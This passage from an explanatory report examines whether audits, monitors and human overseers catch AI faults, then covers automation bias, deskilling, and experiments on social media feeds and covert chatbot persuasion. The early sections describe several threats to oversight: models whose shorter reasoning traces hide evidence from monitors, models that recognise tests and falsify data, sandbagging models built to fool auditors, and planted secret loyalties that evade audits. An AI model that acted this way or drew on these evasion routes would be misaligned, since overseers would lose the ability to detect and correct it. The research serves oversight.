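Monitors that could read the trace still did substantially better than those that saw only actions. Most of the decline came from shorter traces, some nearly empty, that left out evidence a monitor needed. On several tests, the difference largely disappeared when the two models' traces were equally long. It remained when a patient's opinion had influenced the diagnosis, because the trace often gave a reason that looked independent of that opinion.

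OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading traces. The system card adds that a few more declines like this would greatly reduce the company's confidence that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also found that the new model was better behaved overall. Still, the decline means that an institution that relies on monitoring can't assume a monitor tested on one version of a model will work equally well on the next.

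### Rare faults and false alarms

The score for monitors deliberately ignores how common misbehaviour is, so that researchers can compare models that misbehave at different rates. Anyone who has to respond to the alarms can't ignore it. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Its score is 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.89, which is excellent. Now suppose it watches a million actions, ten of which are bad:

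| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Good actions | about 10,000 | about 990,000 | 999,990 |

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is true. At ten minutes per alarm, a person would need nearly 1,700 hours, about a year's work, to check them all and find nine bad actions. For half of the alarms to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one good action in 111,000.

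The agency could send every flagged action to a second monitor. If that monitor had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently of it, it would flag about eight of the nine bad actions and 100 of the 10,000 good ones. People could easily check 108 alarms. But two language models may well misread the same actions, and the second monitor would then remove far fewer false alarms.

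Real false-alarm rates may be much lower than 1%. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's work on 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, and the company's monitor flagged 34 for serious misbehaviour. Even if all 34 flags were wrong, the false-alarm rate for serious misbehaviour would be about 0.06%. The monitor also gave less serious flags to 13.6% of the tasks, which would be a lot for people to check. These counts don't include bad actions the monitor missed.

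At one possible threshold, the auditors in the sabotage study caught 51% of sabotaged projects and wrongly flagged 31% of honest ones. More than half of the projects in the experiment were sabotaged. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% were, about 1.6% of the auditors' alarms would be correct.

### How far the results apply to real faults

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant them with a short, narrow round of training, which changes a small part of the model, and *AuditBench* warns that faults that emerge more diffusely could be harder to detect. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that black-box auditors did better when a model's output readily described its planted bias, with a correlation of 0.79. The output of a model with a natural fault may not describe the fault at all. Taylor and colleagues, however, think their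 sandbagging models may have been harder to detect than models that start sandbagging by accident, because a team built them to fool auditors. Detection rates from these tests could therefore overstate or understate how well auditors would do on real systems.

Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, the figure was 50.6%. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task, but Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model, partly because of this awareness and partly because Apollo had only three days to test it.

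More realistic tests make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. In OpenAI's simulation of past coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model's trace showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so visible awareness does not explain the improvement. But this method misses any awareness that a model does not write down. The theorems on manipulated audits concern a provider that gives auditors different answers from users. A model that recognises tests could produce the same difference without the provider intending it.

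Auditors' findings also depend on what they know to look for. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models with a planted loyalty to a particular party that appeared only under a narrow condition. Five black-box techniques detected nothing as long as the auditors did not know whom the model favoured, even when they knew the condition. Monitors have a similar limitation, since each of OpenAI's evaluations covers one specified property.

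## Studies of people who rely on AI advice

If audits and monitors miss a fault in the benefits agency's model, a caseworker may still notice it while handling a claim. Claim B is that people who rely on a system lose the ability to catch its errors and to do the work without it. Researchers can test this on individuals by including some wrong advice or by taking the advice away.

### The ironies of automation

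The concern is much older than today's AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where machines did the routine work and operators remained responsible for abnormal conditions. These conditions are the hardest to handle, and operators had less practice for them because they no longer ran the plant by hand on ordinary days. The problem grows as the machines improve. Operators who are needed only once a year get almost no practice, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

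The benefits agency organises its work in much the same way. Its software approves every claim that scores 80 or less, so caseworkers see only the suspicious ones. A new caseworker could spend years without learning what an ordinary claim from a self-employed person looks like, and would then have trouble recognising one that the model flagged by mistake.

People may also fail to use skills they still have. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it properly, even when it is wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. Someone with a lot to watch will look less closely at whatever the machine usually gets right. That is often sensible, because checking a system that is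 right 99% of the time is mostly wasted effort, but it makes the remaining errors harder to catch.

### How often people catch wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

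Doctors given misleading advice scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given correct advice. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70% of the participants did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. No group worked without advice, so the trial can't show how the misled doctors would have done on their own. The gap between the groups combines the harm of being misled with the loss of good advice.

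Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, separated the two by having each doctor answer first. Their 46 participants, nearly all dermatologists, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer they saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, with its sources, and could change their own. These are the results, worked out from the study's counts:

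| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctors right before seeing it | Doctors right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

The advice clearly helped overall, and 37 of the 46 doctors improved. But when CORA was wrong, doctors who had been right gave up their correct answer in 17 of 48 cases, and none of those who had been wrong found the right answer. Doctors also rejected correct advice in 61 of the 171 cases where it would have corrected their answer, so they did not simply defer to the system.

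Two studies in pathology seem to show much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists became less accurate with AI in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%.

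Those percentages are low partly because they count every decision, including the many in which the AI was right. The lung model was wrong in only 120 observations, and by the study's strict definition, pathologists adopted its error in 12 of them, or one in ten. The rate per decision shows how much harm automation bias does now. The rate per wrong output is more useful for judging how well people work as a safeguard, because an update could suddenly make wrong outputs much more common.

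### Whether explanations help

The evidence that showing a system's reasons helps people catch its errors is weak. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm.

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the sources served as the explanation, and doctors judged whether each one supported CORA's answer. When a doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched to CORA's answer in 77% of cases if at least one source seemed supportive, and in 34% if none did. The pattern was similar when CORA was wrong. Doctors with a correct answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did.

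The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not choose at random which answers would seem well supported. Wrong answers with convincing sources may have come up on harder questions, and doctors who were already wavering may have judged the sources more generously. Still, the result points to a general limit of explanations. Even one that faithfully names the source behind a wrong answer can persuade people that the answer is right.

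Warnings may work better than explanations. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was deliberately wrong in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each case. Their scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three other language models, so they were closer to a second opinion than an explanation.

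A second opinion is less useful if the other models make the same mistakes. Errors were also far more common in the trial than they would be in a good product. When errors are rare, most warnings could be false alarms that doctors learn to ignore.

### Performance once the aid is gone

Catching errors takes skill, which people usually acquire by doing the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who were new to Trio, a code library for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks using Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

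The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15% of the marks, although Shen and Tamkin put it at 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster either. The largest gap was on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code), which is the skill someone would need to check code written by an AI. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

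*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI help with 26 who did not. Immediately after submitting their programs, 85% of the students without AI help could accurately recall a line of their own code, but only 48% of those with it could. People will find it hard to explain and take responsibility for work they don't remember.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026) found a similar but smaller effect in a simpler task. In their second experiment, 585 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with GPT-5 available in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 71% of these, compared with 77% in the control group. They also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could easily be due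 to chance. An earlier version of the experiment produced a much larger gap, 57% against 74%, but it excluded people who had solved too few of the early problems, a test that weak participants could pass only with AI.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. More of them broke the rules during that test, which may explain about a fifth of the gain. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though this difference is less certain. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found a modest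 average benefit.

A likely reason for the conflict is that some people used AI to understand the work and others used it to avoid the work. Most AI users in the essay experiment asked for explanations. In the fractions experiment, 61% of people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have done better because they were more motivated.

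Experiments in which researchers or teachers choose the kind of help are better evidence. Liu and colleagues cite one by Bastani and colleagues, in which school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) measured learning only in supervised exams. The instructors had to build something of their own, such as a homework assistant based on the course material, and letting students use ChatGPT did not qualify.

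Most of these sessions lasted less than an hour, and most of the participants were learning something new. The results show that AI can keep newcomers from acquiring a skill, but *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) rightly warns that they do not establish lasting skill loss. An institution, however, can eventually lose a skill even if no individual does. The benefits agency would lose the ability to assess claims if its experienced caseworkers retired and their successors never learned how.

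### The colonoscopy study

To find out whether experts lose skills, researchers have to follow them at work. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

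In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The AI ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

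Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain this fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall. The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. They could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The centres were also busier, with 795 examinations in the study from the first period and 1,382 from the second, 734 of them with AI, and hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas.

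Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have got used to waiting for the marks on the screen and looked less carefully on days without them. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors spend less time practising what a tool does reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the task. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is absent or wrong. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

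A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

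The two results are compatible if the effect is temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which doctors may be most likely to miss when they look less carefully. Because every doctor went through the phases in the same order, the less experienced ones may have improved over time, hiding a loss of skill.

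### Better results with a weaker fallback

Even if AI weakens people's unaided work, institutions should not necessarily avoid it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, and only those with the highest score went to two radiologists. The software also helped radiologists spot cancers.

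Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference may be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

This trial provides much stronger evidence than the colonoscopy study, but on a different question. It compared screening with and without AI, while Budzyń and colleagues compared doctors' work without AI before and after its introduction. Gommers and colleagues do not report how well radiologists read mammograms without AI after a period of using it.

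Both effects could occur together. Suppose that AI-supported screening finds 80.5% of cancers, but that after some years the radiologists' detection rate without AI falls from 73.8% to 68%. If the AI is unavailable one day in 50, the overall rate is 0.98 × 80.5% + 0.02 × 68%, or about 80.3%. Patients are far better off than before, and the overall rate hardly reflects the decline in radiologists' detection without AI. That decline matters on the days without AI, and may matter more if an update makes the software miss a type of cancer that radiologists no longer look for themselves. If AI had cut the reading workload by 44%, going back to the old method would also increase it by nearly 80%.

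A decline in doctors' unaided skill can make AI look better than it is. In many trials, the same doctors work with and without AI, and Budzyń and colleagues point out that a loss of skill could lower the results of the group examined without AI. They cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a six-point fall in unaided detection were real and typical of such trials, it could account for most of that increase.

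To see both effects, an institution has to measure people's work with and without the system, starting before it introduces the system. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend treating results with and without AI as separate indicators, and having people practise regularly with the AI switched off. Results with AI are a poor substitute for results without it. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people later did worse alone than their performance with AI had suggested.

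The benefits agency could run such a test on closed claims whose correct outcome it knows, so that no claimant would be harmed. It could give the scores to half of its caseworkers, chosen at random, and to the rest a year later. Every few months, all of them would decide some claims without a score, some with a correct score and some with a deliberately wrong one. If caseworkers who used the scores became worse than their colleagues at deciding claims without one, reliance would be weakening the fallback. The agency could also measure how much correct scores help and how often caseworkers catch wrong ones.

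### Laws that rely on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to remain aware of automation bias. The EU has postponed this requirement until December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Human involvement also matters under the GDPR, whose rules on automated decisions cover only those made without it.

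The doctors in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically and were free to ignore it, yet wrong advice still lowered their scores compared with correct advice. Knowing that AI can be wrong and being free to overrule it are therefore not enough to make oversight effective. The training may still have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group to compare the doctors with.

Overseers can also make results worse. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who saw CORA's answers were right in 608 of 736 decisions, while CORA was right in 644. The doctors were right in 31 cases where CORA was wrong, but wrong in 67 cases where it was right. They would have been more accurate on these questions if they had accepted every answer CORA gave.

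That would be a poor reason to remove the doctors, because multiple-choice questions leave out much of what a doctor learns by examining a patient, and CORA's accuracy could change. If the doctors kept reacting to right and wrong answers as they did in the study, they would do better than the system alone once its accuracy fell below about 76%. Human oversight can protect against a good system getting worse, but only if people can still do the work themselves. A law that only requires a person to be present cannot ensure this. Regulators could instead require institutions to report how many planted errors their overseers catch and whether the overseers' unaided performance is holding up.

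## Observation and field experiments on social media feeds

The benefits agency can test its caseworkers on closed claims because it has a record of every claim and its outcome. Outsiders who want to check a recommender system have no such record, since each user sees one feed and only the operator can see them all. There is also no correct order of posts to compare the feeds with. Researchers therefore study what the system shows to different people, and how people change when it shows them something else.

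### Four ways to study a feed from outside

Researchers can set up automated test accounts that differ in one respect, such as their stated age or the videos they watch to the end, and record what the platform recommends to each. If they run several accounts of each kind and the feeds differ consistently between the kinds, the characteristic they varied is the likely cause. But software doesn't browse like a person, so the feeds may not resemble those of real users, and a platform that recognises the accounts can treat them differently. Researchers also can't use test accounts to measure how a feed changes people's opinions or moods.

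Users can donate data to researchers, for example by installing a browser extension that saves their feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid users of the social network X, formerly Twitter, to save the first 100 posts in two versions of their feed. X's algorithm selected and ordered the posts in one version, while the other showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. Because each person supplied both versions, differences between people could not distort the comparison. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists 27% more often. Conservative posts appeared about 20% more often and liberal posts 3% more often.

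Donated data show what real people see in their feeds, but only for people who agree to share them. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 784 ran the extension. The donated feeds also can't show whether X favours conservative posts on purpose or favours something else those posts have in common, such as the number of replies they attract.

Official research interfaces let researchers search a platform's posts in bulk. They cover far more posts than data donors can supply, but they usually show what people published and how many others liked it, not who saw it. The operator also decides what these interfaces return.

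Researchers can run an experiment without the platform's permission by using a browser tool that reorders a feed. The tool intercepts posts before they appear on screen and moves some up or down. If the researchers choose at random whose feeds it changes, any later difference between the groups is an effect of the new order. The experiment does not show how the platform's own algorithm affects people, because the researchers chose the change. The tool also does not change the feed in the phone app.

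### Access under the Digital Services Act

Platforms used to offer research interfaces voluntarily, so they could withdraw them. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

Article 40 of the DSA has since required the largest platforms and search engines in the EU to give researchers access to their data. Researchers apply to the platform for public data, such as posts, likes and shares, but need approval from a national regulator for internal data. For most large platforms, that regulator is Ireland's. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*, a report on a meeting in Paris in November 2026, mentions two kinds of internal data that would help researchers far more than counts of likes: which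 content individual users saw, and the results of platforms' tests of their own algorithms.

Applicants for internal data must belong to a research institution, have no commercial interest in the work, and study systemic risks or the measures against them. They must also protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Applications opened at the end of October 2025, and one team applied on the first day to study TikTok. The following February it learned that it had failed five of seven conditions, as it describes in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). For example, it had not explained its independence from commercial interests in enough detail.

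Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Weller also described the catalogues in which platforms must list their internal data as highly superficial, so researchers often have to guess what they could ask for.

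Researchers also have trouble getting access to public data. *The DSA Two Years On* (Mason Hayes & Curran, 2026) reports that the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, including its failure to give researchers such data. In February 2026, X was still rejecting requests from researchers who wanted to observe elections, according to *How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?* (Quaritsch, 2026). During Germany's election a year earlier, outsiders had suspected that X's algorithm gave some candidates far more reach than others. Quaritsch judges the available data too incomplete to determine whether platforms did enough about such risks in recent European elections.

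The duties will soon extend beyond feeds. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. Its operator has until January 2027 to comply, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

### When the operator supplies the evidence

The platforms still supply the data, so approval from a regulator would not make the data reliable. At the Paris meeting, the Commission's representative, Victor Alamercery, acknowledged that researchers will have to check internal data against other sources, such as advertising registers and court documents.

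Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report that, around the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official research interface and what its public interface showed. The official data alone would have raised no suspicion. Such a gap does not prove deception, because a technical fault or a delay in updating can also cause an interface to leave out posts. In either case, a researcher who used only the official interface to count posts about a candidate could get the wrong number. Godinot and colleagues also cite a case in which errors in a platform's data undermined published academic work.

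Meta deliberately deleted fraudulent advertisements before Japanese regulators could find them in its advertising library, a searchable public database. Reuters reported in 2025 that the company had tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators were using so that it could repeatedly run the same searches. Godinot and colleagues note that this allowed Meta to avoid a crackdown without paying for systematic checks on its advertisements.

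The deletions protected people from those advertisements, but they also made the regulators' searches a poor guide to the rest. Comparing the library with Meta's live advertisements might not have exposed this, because the deleted ones were gone from both. The regulators would have needed a sample that Meta could not predict, such as advertisements saved by randomly chosen users. This is a practical example of the mathematical result that auditors gain from hiding their questions.

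The case is good evidence for claim A, that audits miss important faults, because a large company did what the theorems only prove is possible. It can't show how common such conduct is, because Reuters uncovered this case but others may have gone undetected.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed of some Facebook and Instagram users with a chronological one. Andrew Guess and colleagues published the results in 2023. Users with the chronological feed saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Researchers also found no effect on polarisation or attitudes in a companion experiment that changed how much content people saw from like-minded sources.

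Many readers took these results as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence. One objection is that Meta changed the algorithm during the study without notice. The comparison was still fair in one respect, because participants were randomly assigned to a feed and both groups lived through the same weeks. But if the changes made the algorithmic feed milder than usual, the experiment could have missed an effect of the ordinary algorithm. An experiment of this kind measures the effects of the algorithm running at the time, which only the operator can describe in detail.

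Cooperation with Meta also had advantages, because researchers who work independently usually have smaller samples and often have to rely on participants to report which feed they used.

### Reordering hostile posts on X

A chronological feed changes many things at once, such as reducing content from strangers and adding news, and these changes may have opposite effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reranked only one kind of content. They recruited American X users in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension that reordered their feed as it loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party and support for political violence. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four.

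The experiment lasted ten days. For the first three, the extension left every feed alone. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants. In a parallel experiment, it inserted extra hostile posts that it had collected from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed as they were. The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), gives these results:

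| Change to the feed | Participants | Exposure to hostile posts, compared with controls | Warmth towards the other party, compared with controls | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | −91% | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | 529 | +23% | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because the two experiments made opposite changes and found opposite effects. Most participants (74%) noticed no difference in their experience of X, so they are unlikely to have just given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

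Piccardi and colleagues compare the effect to about three years of change in how American partisans feel about each other. This comparison helps in judging the effect's size, but not how long it lasts. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness in short surveys within the feed, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey. If the researchers had asked again a month later, they might have found that the warmth toward opposing partisans had faded too.

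The experiment also does not show how far X's own algorithm promotes hostility. Piccardi and colleagues suspect that it does, because political posts get more likes and replies than other posts and the algorithm rewards engagement. But they found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. An algorithm that rewards engagement may therefore show people more political posts without favouring the most hostile ones.

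### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's real algorithm in 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers paid people to use one or the other, assigned at random, and surveyed 4,965 American users after about seven weeks. Some participants had to switch feeds and others kept the one they already had, so the researchers could measure both the effect of turning the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed and the effect of turning it off for people who had been using the algorithmic one.

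| Outcome | Effect of turning the algorithm on (percentage points) | Effect of turning it off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities that match Republicans' | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

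The effects of turning the algorithm on are all unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain all the effects of turning it off. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party. People may hold such loyalties more firmly than their opinions about current events.

The results suggest a new way to interpret the experiments with Meta's platforms, which only turned the algorithm off. If an algorithm changes people's views when they first use it and the change lasts, turning it off years later will have no visible effect. There would also be no effect if the algorithm had never changed anyone's views, so an experiment that only turns an algorithm off can't distinguish the two cases.

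### Whether the effects lasted

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that first exposure to the algorithm has persistent effects. They inferred this by comparing people who had chosen the chronological feed with people who had mostly kept the default, since nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again. The two groups may differ in other ways. Perhaps people who choose a chronological feed are more interested in politics and react more strongly to a change, while the others were never affected much. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but these did not include personality.

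The accounts people follow provide better evidence of persistence. Those who turned the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that, at the end of the experiment, these people's chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off would therefore not have restored their old feeds. This finding comes from the smaller group who ran the extension, and it concerns only what people would see. That their opinions would have stayed the same is an inference.

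Users could turn the algorithm off in a moment, and a regulator could require platforms to make the chronological feed the default. Neither step would undo the choices people had already made under the algorithm's influence, but people can still unfollow accounts, so the change is not irreversible in the way that Hacker and colleagues' criterion for systemic risk requires. Leaving the platform may also affect users' politics. When researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook in 2018, political polarisation fell. A similar experiment in 2020 suggested that deactivation reduced votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold set in advance.

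A direct test would turn the algorithm on for some people, turn it off for a random half of them after two months, and survey everyone again after six months. The test would need to be repeated on other platforms, because the effects on X were concentrated among Republicans and independents and depend on what X's owner wanted its algorithm to promote in the summer of 2023.

### Covert persuasion by a chatbot

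An operator could go further than reordering posts and have a system argue for a position without telling anyone. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people, whom they assigned at random to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- People in the covert group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
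- People in the control group used an ordinary chatbot.
- People in the open group also used an ordinary chatbot, but then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

Covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Studies that assign people to a persuasive conversation find large effects. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute study in which AI changed people's views by about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Velez and colleagues argue that such studies probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users have a political argument.

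This result limits what follows from claim A. An audit might miss a chatbot that secretly argues against its users, but here such a chatbot had little effect on them. Topic and timing probably explain much of this, since the chatbot had to wait for its users to bring up one particular policy, whereas a feed can show political posts unprompted. About half of the posts in the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected were political, which may be why turning on X's algorithm had larger effects over a similar period. However, the two experiments measured different opinions, so their numbers are only roughly comparable.

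Even 1 percentage point could matter in a close election. If an operator moved 50 million voters by 1 point in the same direction, half a million would change their minds. But the chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed people in both directions. The experiment was also too small to measure a 1-point effect precisely. To reliably detect a 1-point difference between two groups on an evenly divided yes-or-no question, researchers need about 40,000 people in each group, unless they can use earlier answers to reduce the noise.

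### Effects on a whole population

All of these experiments compare people who live in the same society, which can hide an effect that reaches everyone. Suppose a ranking algorithm rewards angry posts, and politicians respond by writing angrier ones. People with a chronological feed follow the same politicians, so they see angrier posts too.

A simple model makes this clearer. Let a person's hostility towards the other party be

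hostility = *h* + *a* × *x* + *b* × *s*

where *h* is the level without any algorithm, *x* is 1 if the person has the algorithmic feed and 0 if not, and *s* is the share of the population that has it. The number *a* is the effect of one's own feed, and *b* is the effect of living among people who use the algorithm. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 8, introducing the algorithm for everyone raises hostility by 10 points.

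Researchers now give 5,000 out of 50 million users a chronological feed. For these users, *x* falls from 1 to 0, but *s* hardly changes because politicians still write for everyone else. The users' hostility falls by 2 points. The experiment measures *a* correctly but misses four-fifths of the total effect. A larger sample would estimate *a* more precisely but still would not measure *b*.

The true harm may be no greater than the experiments show, because *b* could just as well be zero or negative. If an algorithm favours one side's posts, the other side may notice and campaign harder, which would make the effect on the population smaller than the effect on individuals. Opposing campaigns that both persuade people may also cancel out. The gap between *a* and *a* + *b* is a limit of the method, and anyone who claims that the experiments miss a harm because of it needs separate evidence for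 *b*.

To get that evidence, researchers have to compare whole communities. A platform could change its algorithm in randomly chosen regions and leave it alone in others, and researchers could then see whether politicians and news outlets, as well as users, behave differently. This would still understate *b* somewhat, because posts cross regional borders. Only the operator can run such an experiment, but platforms constantly test new features, and some of those tests may cover whole regions or countries. Researchers can request these internal results under Article 40.

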